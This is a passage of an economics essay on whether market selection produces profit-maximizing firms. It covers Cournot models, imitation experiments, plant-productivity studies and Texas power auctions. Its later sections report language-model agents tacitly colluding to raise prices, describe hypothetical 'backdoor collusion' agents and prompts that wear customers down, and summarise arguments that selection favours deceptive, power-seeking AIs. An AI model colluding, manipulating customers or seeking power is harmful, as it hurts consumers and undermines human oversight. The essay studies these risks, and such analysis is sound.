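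The two versions have the same strategies and market but different survivors, because the copiers judge success differently. The criterion for selection depends on how members of the population fail, grow and get copied. It may be the chance of never running out of capital, the growth rate of wealth, or last year's return, and it need not match any firm's or investor's goal.

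## When firms with aims other than profit earn more

In an industry with only two or three firms, each firm's best decision depends on its rivals' decisions, unlike a gambler's best stake, which doesn't depend on what other gamblers do. In such an industry, a firm that aims at something other than profit can earn more than one that aims at profit. A firm with a single rival knows that its output moves the price and that the rival will react, whereas each firm in Blume and Easley's economy took prices as given, even though prices changed as firms grew.

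Suppose two cement plants, East and West, supply an isolated town. A ton costs 10 dollars to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of tons the two plants make in a day. Economists call this a Cournot market: firms choose quantities, and total output determines the price. If East makes q tons and West makes r, East's daily profit is

(90 − q − r) × q

East's profit is highest when it makes q = (90 − r)/2 tons, where r is West's output in tons, so East's best output falls by half a ton for every extra ton West makes. If both plants maximize profit, each makes 30 tons, the price is $40 a ton, and each earns $900. This is the market's Nash equilibrium, in which neither plant can earn more by changing only its own output. Each would earn $1,012.50 if both made 22.5 tons, but then either could earn more by increasing its output.

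### Paying a manager to overproduce

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) examines what owners in such markets should reward their managers for. Suppose East's owner publicly offers the manager a bonus of 22.50 dollars a ton on top of a reward for profit, and lowers the manager's salary so that total pay stays the same. The manager now behaves as if each ton were 22.50 dollars cheaper to make, and wants to produce (112.5 − r)/2 tons when West produces r. West expects this and produces less. Neither firm wants to change its output once East makes 45 tons and West makes 22.5. The price is then 32.50 dollars a ton, and East earns 1,012.50 dollars while West earns 506. East's owner, who cares only about profit, earns more by employing a manager who also cares about output.

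West's owner can do the same. If East's bonus is s and West's is t, East's profit works out as

(90 − s − t)(90 + 2s − t) / 9

and East's best bonus is (90 − t)/4. That is 22.50 when West offers nothing. When both owners choose well, each offers 18 dollars, each plant makes 36 tons, and each earns 648. They would both be better off without bonuses, but an owner who dropped the bonus alone would earn only 576.

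The best distortion of managers' incentives depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd find that it is smaller when owners are unsure of future costs as they write the contract, and larger when the two firms' costs tend to move together. If firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, the distortion reverses, and owners want managers who are less eager to sell than a profit maximizer. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, similarly finds that these incentives push quantity competition toward the perfectly competitive outcome and price competition toward the collusive one.

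Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, show that the cement plant result holds widely, and they explicitly use it to challenge Alchian and Friedman. With a bonus of only 3 dollars, East makes 32 tons instead of 30. If West stayed at 30, East would earn 896 dollars, a loss of 4. But West cuts its output to 29, which raises the price by a dollar on all 32 of East's tons, so East earns 928. This works generally because a small departure from the most profitable output reduces profit very little, and the rival's reaction adds more than that.

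In Heifetz and colleagues' model, each player maximizes actual payoff plus a bias of any strength, including zero, such as spite, altruism or concern for status. In almost every game and for almost every kind of bias, some nonzero strength raises the player's actual payoff. So if types with higher actual payoffs become more common, the population never converges on pure payoff maximizers. Which bias helps depends on the game. If a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite lowers it, and vice versa. In the cement market, spite helps because a manager who dislikes West's profits makes more cement.

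### What the rival has to notice

All this depends on West knowing what East's manager wants. If East's owner keeps the bonus secret, West goes on making 30 tons. The manager then makes about 41, and East earns 773 dollars instead of 900.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that when randomly matched players cannot observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs. In the cement market, that means 30 tons each. The theory is less complete for players who can partly observe each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which biased players survive even though rivals observe their biases with some error, but technical problems prevented them from proving a general result.

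These models also assume that players always settle into an equilibrium given what they want, which rules out many strategies they might use. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call this restriction artificial. In the cement market, for example, suppose East has no bonus and no clever owner, and makes 45 tons a day because it always has. If West adjusts its output to what East made last week, West will end up at 22.5 tons, and East will earn 1,012.50, the same as it would with a carefully designed goal. West doesn't need to know East's aims if it can watch East's output for long enough.

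### Losing profit and coming out ahead

A firm can also gain on its rival without changing the rival's behavior. Suppose both plants make 30 tons and East raises its output to 35. The price falls to 35 dollars, and East's profit drops from 900 dollars to 875, while West's drops to 750. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this spiteful behavior and uses it to argue against Friedman. East is less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than West. The argument requires market power, since a firm too small to move the price cannot reduce its rivals' profits by overproducing.

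Whether spite helps East survive also depends on which plants it competes with. If a hundred towns each have two cement plants, and investors put their money into whichever plants earn most, East's 875 is more than West earns but less than the 900 earned by each of the 198 plants elsewhere. Spite helps East survive when its only rival is West, for example when the town will soon have room for only one plant.

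Imitation can also make the contest local. Suppose each plant copies whichever of the two earned more in the last period, and occasionally tries something new. Both sell at the same price, so the plant that makes more cement earns more as long as that price is above 10 dollars. In the table, East tries a series of experiments, and West copies each one.

| East's output | West's output | Price | East's profit | West's profit |
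|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | $40 | $900 | $900 |
| 35 | 30 | $35 | $875 | $750 |
| 35 | 35 | $30 | $700 | $700 |
| 40 | 35 | $25 | $600 | $525 |
| 40 | 40 | $20 | $400 | $400 |
| 45 | 40 | $15 | $225 | $200 |
| 45 | 45 | $10 | $0 | $0 |

Each experiment lowers East's profit but looks like a success to a plant that only compares itself with its neighbor. The process stops when the price equals cost. If East then went back to 40 tons, it would earn 200 dollars, but West would earn 225, so East would copy West and return to 45. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that when identical firms imitate in this way and experiments are rare, a price equal to cost is the only outcome that lasts.

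The result is awkward for both sides of the old dispute. Selection brings the industry to exactly the textbook outcome of perfect competition, with every firm acting as if it took the price as given and maximized profit. But the firms reach the competitive price by ignoring their own profit, and either plant could earn 506 dollars a day by halving its output.

In theory, a tiny difference in fixed costs can undo this, as Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) show in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. If East's fixed costs are 50 dollars lower than West's, East can cut output from 45 to 44 tons and still earn 94 dollars while West earns 45. West copies the cut, not realizing that East's advantage comes from its lower fixed costs. Output can then drift to any level at which both firms produce the same amount.

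Apesteguia and colleagues tested this on 45 students in London, who played in groups of three over 60 rounds. The students weren't told how their payoffs worked, but saw what the others did and earned. An output of 20 each would have maximized joint profit, 30 was the Nash equilibrium, and 40 was the competitive level. Average output was 34.1 in groups with equal costs and 34.7 in groups where one player had a hidden cost advantage. In both types of group, the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level. The predicted fragility therefore did not appear.

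Sixty rounds may have been too few to show how people behave in the long run. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), in *From imitation to collusion*, ran a similar experiment for 1,200 periods. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 periods, but began to fall after about 100 and eventually dropped to well within the collusive range, without levelling off at the Nash equilibrium. Copying the most profitable rival cannot lower output like that when costs are equal, so the players must have started doing something else.

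### Language models in a quantity-setting market

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) gave language models this kind of decision. In each period, an agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It saw its own past decisions, costs and profits, along with the market price and total output, but not the equations behind them.

Its opponent was one of three types. A Nash agent always made the equilibrium choice. A best-response agent, like West in the story about habit, chose whatever would have been most profitable given the other firm's last output. The third type was another language model.

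GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, found the equilibrium in all three runs against the Nash agent, after 30 periods on average. GPT-4o did so in two runs out of three and GPT-4 Turbo in one. Against best-response agents, GPT-4 again settled at the equilibrium, with average prices within 1% of the equilibrium price. But when two GPT-4 agents competed with each other in nine runs of 300 periods, they sometimes produced as little as half the equilibrium output, and average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the equilibrium price. Profits were usually above the equilibrium level, though the two agents didn't always share the gains evenly.

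Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion and argue that it was deliberate, because the agents invested close to the optimal amount and would have reached the equilibrium in about three rounds if both had switched to best responses at any point. Neither fact proves intent. Investing the maximum was the right choice in every period, so an agent could learn it once and repeat it, whereas the best output depends on what the rival does, which keeps changing. Being close to the equilibrium also doesn't explain why the agents didn't move to it. Better evidence that the collusion was deliberate is that the same model found the right output whenever its opponent was predictable.

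They also ran markets of five GPT-4 firms, which started with between 5% and 35% of sales. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above the equilibrium. The four larger firms held back output, which let the smallest produce more than its equilibrium amount and earn more than twice its equilibrium profit. When best-response agents replaced the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the equilibrium and the smallest firm stopped overproducing.

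### Pricing agents and their opponents

A market is even harsher when the cheapest seller gets every customer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, set up such a market with two sellers of identical goods. Each unit costs 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and sellers who tie split the sales. In theory, the sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost, here no higher than 0.126.

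Bichler and colleagues ran most of the agents on Google's Gemini 3 Flash but connected the model to the market in different ways. A full-history agent sets one price every period after reading a record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. A summary agent gets only a summary of how its product has sold at the prices it charged. Every 25 periods it assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and the software draws prices using those probabilities until the next revision.

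Two full-history agents kept prices so high that consumers got only 15% of the available gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. With two summary agents, consumers got 95%. In a related market with differentiated goods, the information given to the model mattered more than the format of its output. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the markup over the competitive level, while switching the output from one price to a set of probabilities made little difference.

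In ten runs of 2,000 periods against each of four standard learning algorithms, the summary agent earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting them. Many such algorithms treat each price as a separate option and have to learn about them one at a time. An agent that treats prices as a scale can infer that if nobody bought at 0.25, nobody would have bought at 0.30 either. With enough time, most of the algorithms would have settled near the competitive price, but those without access to the rival's price needed hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

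A short formula can imitate the summary agent's pricing. Bichler and colleagues wrote a rule that mostly repeats its recent prices, favors those that have earned good profits, and tends to avoid going higher. When the rule replaced the summary agent, it ended up at nearly the same prices, with an average error of 0.02.

The full-history agent's results varied far more with its opponent. It earned 63% of the profit against Exp3, one of the slow learning algorithms. The table shows its results in some other pairings, each from a single run. The profit shares for the first two opponents cover the whole run, and the rest cover the last 100 of 300 periods. The summary agents in the table reprice every period.

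| Opponent | Full-history agent's share of profit | Price late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that raises its price after a sale and cuts it after none | about 50% | 0.36 |
| Coin betting, a learning algorithm that uses the rival's price | 29% | about 0.19 |
| Summary agent that sees the rival's price | 34% | 0.36 |
| Summary agent that doesn't | 29% | 0.26 |
| Summary agent that names a single price and sees the rival's | 14% | 0.28 |
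| Summary agent that names a single price and doesn't | 75% | 0.25 |

Against the summary agent in the third row, the full-history agent held its price at the ceiling for the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step in the other periods, when it took the whole market. Changing the underlying model changed the winner again. When both agents in the fifth row used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, they ended in an even split at the ceiling. With the model's reasoning turned on, the full-history agent took 96%.

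An agent's share of the profit is also a poor guide to how much it earns. When Bichler and colleagues added a second summary agent to the market in the third row, the full-history agent's share rose from 34% to 89%, but its profit fell from about 87 per period to 16 at most because the price dropped almost to cost. A company that judged its pricing agent by whether it beat the competition would prefer the market with the added agent, even though its own agent earned less there.

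Suppose companies did judge by profit, and kept replacing their agents with copies of whichever kind earned more. The experiments give a rough idea of what would happen, although the summary agents that played each other repriced less often than those in the mixed markets. Two full-history agents each earn about 42% of what a monopolist could, and two summary agents earn 2% or 3% each. When one of each kind meet and both see prices, the full-history agent earns 33% and the summary agent 65%. Each kind therefore earns more than the other when it is rare enough, so if companies met at random, neither would drive out the other. The population would settle at a little under 60% full-history agents, the share at which both kinds earn the same.

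## How strongly real markets weed out unprofitable firms

Census records of individual plants show large differences in efficiency between factories that make the same product. If competition were as strict as Enke supposed, the less efficient ones would have closed, and those left would be about equally efficient.

Economists usually measure a plant's productivity as total factor productivity, its output divided by a weighted combination of its labor, capital and materials. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. If both pay the same prices for those inputs, the less productive plant's unit costs are almost twice as high. Labor productivity, which ignores differences in equipment, varies even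 more. Conversable Economist's *the dispersion of high and low productivity firms within an industry* (2019) summarizes newer US data in which workplaces at the 75th percentile are about 2.4 times as productive as those at the 25th.

Less productive plants are more likely to close. Syverson calls this a robust finding that hardly varies with country, period or industry, so selection certainly operates. But productivity advantages fade, which limits the time selection has to work. A plant's productivity this year predicts its productivity next year with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. If that relationship held every year, a plant 50% more productive than its rivals today would on average be only 3% to 14% ahead five years later. Economists call such differences persistent, which is true from year to year, but firms growing by reinvesting their profits can take decades to shift an industry. Measurement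 errors probably make the advantages appear to fade faster than they do.

### Efficient plants and profitable plants

Most census data record a plant's revenue but not how many units it made, so high prices can be mistaken for efficiency. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker each hour and sells them for 2 dollars each. Another makes 80 but charges 3 dollars because it has no local competitors. The second bakes less bread per worker but looks more productive, because it earns 240 dollars per worker-hour and the first earns 200.

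Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival, using industries with nearly uniform products for which they had both prices and quantities. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive, and studies that used revenue alone had understated both effects. Exit therefore depends on profitability, as the market selection hypothesis predicts, but a plant can be profitable because of its location or loyal customers, so it may well outlive a more efficient one.

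### Resources that stay in the wrong place

Selection can also work without firms closing, if better firms attract capital and workers from worse ones. When that process is complete, an extra unit of capital and labor earns the same everywhere, since otherwise someone could gain by moving it. Hsieh (2014), in *Sources of Productivity Growth*, puts the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of these returns at 1.97 in the United States in 1987, 6.49 in China in 1998 and 8.17 in India in 1989.

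Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, calculated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India if capital and labor moved between plants until the gaps in their returns were no larger than in the United States. Productivity would rise this much even if no plant adopted better methods. Klenow (2022) adds that returns are highest in the physically most efficient plants, especially in developing economies, which means that these plants are too small. Much of this pattern persists over time.

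Such calculations treat every measured gap as real. Klenow also notes that much of the variation in output per unit of capital in US manufacturing is between plants owned by the same firm. Weak competition between firms can't directly cause that variation. Either head offices distribute machines badly among their own plants or, more likely in many cases, the accounts misstate the machines' value.

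### Badly managed firms that stay open

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, directly measured management practices, one possible cause of the gaps. They surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored each from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, including how it tracked performance, set targets and rewarded people. When a second interviewer spoke to a different manager at the same firm, the two scores agreed well.

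Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, grew faster and survived more often, but there was still a long tail of very badly managed firms. Weak competition and the custom of handing the family firm to the eldest son together accounted for about half of that tail. The survey later grew to over 12,000 firms in 35 countries, and PEDL (2017) reports the same links with profit, growth and survival.

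Selection would produce better management under stronger competition, but so would frightened managers working harder. Bloom and Van Reenen mention both channels, and their comparison doesn't separate them. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that older firms are better managed than younger ones and differ less from each other in management quality. This would happen if the worst firms had closed, though learning could have the same effect. They also found a tighter link between good management and firm size where competition is stronger. That is better evidence of selection because it suggests that competition moves business toward the better-managed firms.

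An experiment in India tested whether bad management was a mistake. Between 2008 and 2011, researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large textile firms and compared them with plants that got little help. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year and led the firms to open more plants within three years. Many owners had not known that the practices existed or that they were profitable.

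Competition had not removed these firms because the better ones could not easily grow at their expense, which the researchers attribute to limits on managers' time. The sample was only 17 firms, but random assignment rules out many of the hidden differences that could explain the survey results.

Most of the team returned in 2017 and published the results as *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The experimental plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the others. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had demonstrably spread between firms. The workshop branches that inherit their parent's rule are therefore fairly realistic. Rivals that copy a better method seem to be rarer, at least in this industry.

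### One price in every store

All of this concerns how well firms run their operations. Economists have also tested whether surviving firms choose the most profitable prices, which is closer to what Friedman claimed.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although incomes and competition vary widely by location. They estimated how sensitive each store's customers were to price and calculated the most profitable price for each store. The median chain gave up about $16 million of profit a year by not charging those prices.

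A chain can get its prices quite wrong without losing a large share of its profit. Suppose a product costs 2 dollars, the elasticity of demand is 2 in a rich suburb and 3 in a poor one, and the store in each suburb would sell 100 units at 3.50 dollars. The most profitable prices are 4 dollars in the rich suburb and 3 dollars in the poor one. A chain that charges 3.33 dollars in both loses only about 3% of its possible profit.

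DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that differences in average prices *between* chains were broadly in line with what would maximize profit, although prices in individual branches were not. Investors fund, and creditors close, the chain as a whole, and its overall price level matters far more to its survival than the price of soup in one branch.

### Selling electricity in Texas

Economists usually have to estimate a firm's costs from the same prices they want to judge. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, avoided this problem because they had detailed data on the cost of running each Texas power plant.

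Generators in Texas sold most of their electricity through private contracts. For last-minute adjustments, the grid operator ran an auction in which each firm stated how much it would raise or cut its output at various prices. A firm producing more than it has promised wants a high price in this auction, and a firm producing less wants a low one. A firm producing exactly what it has promised has no reason to bid anything but its cost. Hortaçsu and Puller could therefore infer the secret amount each firm had promised from the point where its bids crossed its costs, and then work out its most profitable bids. They did this for an early evening hour on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003.

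The table shows average profits per auction hour for seven of the 35 firms, measured relative to what each would have made by staying out of the auction.

| Firm | Sales with the best bids (megawatts) | Possible profit | Actual profit | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 507 | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| TXU | 441 | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | 408 | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| Guadalupe | 396 | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |
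| Central Power and Light | 352 | $2,407 | $185 | 8% |
| City of Bryan | 56 | $488 | $221 | 45% |
| Denton | 3 | $31 | $11 | 35% |

The median firm achieved 15%, and two firms would have done better by not bidding at all. Most asked too much to raise output and offered too little to cut it, so they missed profitable sales. On one evening in May 2002, Guadalupe had a unit that could raise or cut output at a cost of 28 dollars per megawatt-hour, but it would not raise output until the price reached 33 dollars or cut it until the price fell to 11.

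Traders could have come close to the best bids without hindsight. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a crude rule that used only information the traders had, which was to assume that rivals would bid as they did three days earlier and choose the best response. The rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, against $1,204 for perfect bidding. Only Reliant came close to matching the rule.

These errors were expensive for customers and society as well as for the firms. In the hours with complete data, actual bidding made the adjustments 27% more costly than necessary. About four fifths of the waste came from firms that bid badly, rather than from large companies exploiting their market power. That figure rests on only 62 of 220 auction periods. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) later confirmed in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* that Texas generators differed greatly in how strategically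 they bid, and that this raised production costs.

### Whether the mistakes are real

Defenders of profit maximization can reply that the firms face costs the economists left out. A market participant in Texas estimated that a simple trading operation would cost 3 million dollars to set up and 1 million a year to run, or about 114 dollars for every hour of the year. Denton could never earn more than about 31 dollars an hour from the auction, so ignoring it was more profitable than taking part.

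Guadalupe's loss is harder to excuse. It lost 2,240 dollars in the hour studied, which over 250 such weekdays would come to 560,000 dollars, more than half the annual cost of a trading desk. Hortaçsu and Puller think fixed costs can explain the overall pattern, but they also describe their three-day rule as easy to add to the software that generators already used. Firms without a desk could also buy bidding services from other companies. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done. Alchian had warned that trial and error fails when a firm can't tell whether a trial succeeded.

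The hidden-cost reply is more convincing in retail. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, studied nearly 50,000 products in 17,184 stores. In their view, a manager often can't tell from one store's sales how its customers respond to prices, so setting a separate price for each store may look hopeless. A chain might also worry about its image, or expect rivals to compete less fiercely if it commits to one price everywhere. People in the industry mentioned brand image to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, but they also mentioned inertia.

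Without an independent estimate of the hidden cost, this defense can make any behavior look optimal. The Indian experiment is the most useful test because it changed firms' practices and measured the result. The main obstacle to adopting those practices was ignorance. If ignorance counts as a cost of information, then a firm can be "maximizing profit" while missing a 17% productivity gain it doesn't know about.

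A second reply is that firms make fewer large errors where more money is at stake. The Texas data support this on average, since firms achieved about five percentage points more of their possible profit for each extra 100 megawatts of potential sales. But potential sales alone explained only 15% of the variation between firms. Guadalupe had nearly as much at stake as Calpine and did far worse, while Bryan, a small city utility, beat TXU. Investor-owned utilities did no better than city-owned ones, so the weak bidders evidently did not lack the desire for profit.

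Defenders can also reply that business moves toward better firms even if many poor ones remain. Syverson attributes a substantial part of overall productivity growth to this movement, and the management surveys support this. This is the most convincing of the three replies, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's, because an industry can improve steadily through reallocation while many of its firms stay far from maximizing profit. The improvement isn't guaranteed either. Hsieh finds that resource allocation improved in China but apparently worsened in Indian manufacturing after the late 1980s.

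### What makes selection strong or weak

The size of the profit gap matters most when a firm has no other source of profit. The Texas auction handled only 2% to 5% of the state's electricity. If generators made no mistakes in their private contracts, the average firm could have been earning 80% of its total possible profit while bidding terribly in the auction. Winter makes a similar point that a good solution to one problem can make up for mistakes elsewhere.

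Syverson argues in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* that high-cost producers are also more likely to survive where buyers cannot easily switch suppliers. Bloom and Van Reenen cite Syverson's related work on American concrete makers. Where competition was tougher, average productivity was higher and varied less between producers, because the least efficient had left the market. In India, by contrast, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, attribute the survival of badly run mills to constraints on both entry and growth.

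Outside money can keep a firm going after its own profits have run out. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes how large Japanese banks kept lending to otherwise insolvent companies. Their survival reduced the profits of healthy competitors and discouraged new ones from entering, so selection worked partly in reverse. Family ownership can have a similar but milder effect. Bloom and Van Reenen note that some families accept a lower return on their capital because they enjoy running the firm that bears their name.

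As Winter argued, time helps only if conditions stay stable. The weaker Texas bidders improved by about ten percentage points a year, and at that rate the median firm would need more than six years to reach Reliant's level. Hortaçsu and Puller tracked the same firms over time, so this improvement came from adaptation, not from bad bidders failing. Adjustment was somewhat faster in a deregulated British electricity market, where Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues found that bidding fitted the theory of profit-maximizing rivals after three to four years (cited in Kasberger and Woodward 2025). Kasberger and Woodward don't think that theory applies to auctions that are rare, newly deregulated or recovering from a large shock.

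## What is copied and selected when companies sell AI agents

In the Indian textile experiment, better methods spread between plants of the same firm but rarely to other firms. A company can copy a good AI agent exactly, as often as it likes. Agents therefore seem much better suited to selection than factories, but an agent has several layers, and different people copy and discard each one.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that train their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that adapt models trained by others for particular uses, such as Decagon and Sierra. Suppose an online shoe shop rents an agent from a vendor of the second kind to answer refund requests. The vendor has written a prompt (standing instructions in ordinary language), connected the model to the shop's order records and capped the refunds it can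 grant.

Lewontin's three conditions all hold here. Agents vary because developers choose different designs and training data, and vendors write different prompts. They differ in success because shops renew some contracts and cancel others, users leave, investors withdraw money and developers retire old models.

AI agents inherit traits in several ways. Training sets the numbers inside a network, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights gets an exact duplicate of the network. A developer that trains a successor may compute new weights but reuse much of the data, code and methods. Rivals also imitate each other. For example, Shahidi and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied Deep Research, a Google agent that searches the web and writes reports. Researchers at Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research add that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits,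 as firms do in Nelson and Winter's theory.

Animal breeders have an equation for how much heredity matters:

R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the advantage of the selected parents over the average, h² is the share of that advantage that passes to their offspring, and R is the resulting improvement. Suppose a vendor tests ten prompts and keeps one with which its agent resolves 10 percentage points more requests than the average. If the vendor copies the prompt to more servers running the same model, h² is 1 and the gain is 10 points. If the model's developer then replaces the model and only half of the prompt's advantage carries over, the gain is 5 points. Both figures assume that none of the 10 points came from luck in the test, because any part that did would disappear in either case.

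However, choosing among ten thousand exact copies of one agent achieves nothing, because they are all the same. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they multiply without varying. A population of copies of an agent changes only when somebody alters the weights, the prompt or the tools.

### Four units of selection

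A unit of selection is the thing that survives, grows or gets copied. The market for AI agents has at least four such units. The paces in the table are rough estimates.

| Unit | Who keeps or drops it | What helps it last | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Investors, large customers | Expected future profit | Years |
| Model | The developer, companies that build on it | Test scores, cost per task, few scandals | Months |
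| Product | Business buyers and users | Visible results, price, ease of installation | Months to a year |
| Prompt or configuration | The vendor's engineers, or a program they run | The score they have chosen to track | Hours to days |

A developer's success doesn't guarantee that each of its agents works well. A developer can survive with a poor refund agent if its model sells well to programmers, just as Texas generators could survive bad bids in an auction that handled little of their electricity.

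The people who choose an agent also may not be the people it serves. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A marketplace that supplies the shopping agent has a reason to keep one that steers shoppers toward profitable goods, while a shopper who brings their own agent would drop it for doing that.

How often selection happens also matters. Suppose the vendor tests a new prompt every week and keeps whichever closes the most requests in a single conversation. A prompt that wears customers down until they give up would do well on this test. The shop may notice a year later that fewer customers come back, and cancel the contract. By then, about fifty rounds of selection will have favored wearing customers down, and only one will have favored keeping the shop happy.

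### Better and worse than firms

Winter's conditions are that a good rule already exists, lasts, spreads when it is profitable, faces a steady environment and isn't diluted by newcomers. AI agents meet some of these conditions much better than lamp makers do. A lamp maker's routines depend on what its staff remember, while a model's weights stay the same until someone changes them. Growth is also easier. Shahidi and colleagues call the supply of AI agents "virtually unconstrained", because copying software costs nothing, although running it still takes computing power. The better pricing rule took decades to spread through the lamp trade, but a vendor can move all its customers to a better prompt in an afternoon.

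The vendor can also run far more trials. Suppose one prompt resolves 80% of requests and another 82%. By the usual statistical formula, a test with about 6,000 requests per prompt will detect the difference four times out of five. A shop that gets 2,000 requests a day can finish that test in six days, whereas the Texas generators often couldn't tell whether their past bids had been good.

But fast selection on a common measure can spread a rare fault before anyone has seen it. Suppose the better prompt also makes the agent send a customer's address to a stranger once in every 100,000 requests. This fault has about a 6% chance of appearing in 6,000 requests. If the vendor then installs the prompt in 500 such shops, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

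Winter's account fits agents less well where there are few alternatives to select from. Suppose one in twenty approaches to training produces agents that handle refunds very well. If five developers each pick their own approach, there is only a 23% chance that any of them has a good one. If one in twenty prompts is good, a vendor that tries a hundred has a 99% chance of finding one. The market can therefore select among many prompts but only a few developers, and one lucky contract or badly timed lawsuit can decide which developers survive.

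Rivals soon copied Google's Deep Research, so the invention did less for Google's market share than it might have. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when companies share improvements so freely, because the lines of descent become tangled. This is right about selection among developers, but the method itself still spread, and faster than it would have if it could spread only by Google outgrowing its rivals.

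Outside money weakens the link between profit and survival. Investors have financed OpenAI and other developers through years of losses in the hope of large profits later. Suppose one refund agent costs a dollar per request to run and sells for 50 cents, while an equally good one costs 70 cents and sells for 80. Shops will choose the first, even though it loses money on every request. The subsidized agent then takes business from the profitable one, as insolvent Japanese firms did when banks kept them going. The developer's survival depends on what investors expect, at least until they stop funding it.

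Conditions are also unlikely to stay the same long enough for selection to work. If a developer replaces its models every few months, most of them will never face a problem that comes up once a decade, such as a recall of half the shop's stock. Like the new firms in Winter's account, each replacement may also bring back a fault that buyers had eliminated from the previous version.

### Agents that meet other agents

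In the refund example, the shop can judge an agent by its own results. Hadfield and Koh point out that this often fails, because an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Some agents may cooperate best with copies of themselves, which would make them more useful as more buyers own the same kind. Others may do well because they exploit a popular type. The pricing agents that Bichler and colleagues tested seemed to work that way. Each kind earned more when it was rare, so no test of a single agent could have identified which kind would do best.

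Hadfield and Koh also describe how a seller could organize "backdoor collusion" by selling competing shops an agent that keeps prices high when it meets copies of itself. Each shop would be pleased with its purchase, and the agent would spread at the expense of the shops' customers. Economists have already modeled sellers who choose among pricing algorithms, but the choice of AI agents is much wider because buyers can retrain many models on their own data and some developers publish model weights for anyone to modify.

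Copying also spreads the same errors to many firms, which Hadfield and Koh raise as a risk to the whole economy. Blume and Easley had allowed for a market in which firms' errors cancel out, but errors that come from the same model don't cancel. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent misreads a new refund law. If a hundred shops use independent agents, about five will get it wrong and lose business to the others. If all hundred use one model, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 5% chance that everybody does. When everybody gets it wrong, no shop falls behind its rivals, so competition among the shops doesn't remove the fault.

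### Evolution or breeding

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions, and that because natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, it will tend to produce selfish AIs. In this argument, competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and let them make more and more decisions, because those that don't would fall behind rivals that do. Hendrycks expects the agents that win to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

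"Selfish" has an unusually broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build smarter successors counts as selfish if the successors happen to be harder for people to interpret, even if the AI has no wish to survive.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. So the conditions alone don't determine which traits will spread. That depends on who controls reproduction, and at present people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, but they don't claim it guarantees safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and may well breed AI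 weapons.

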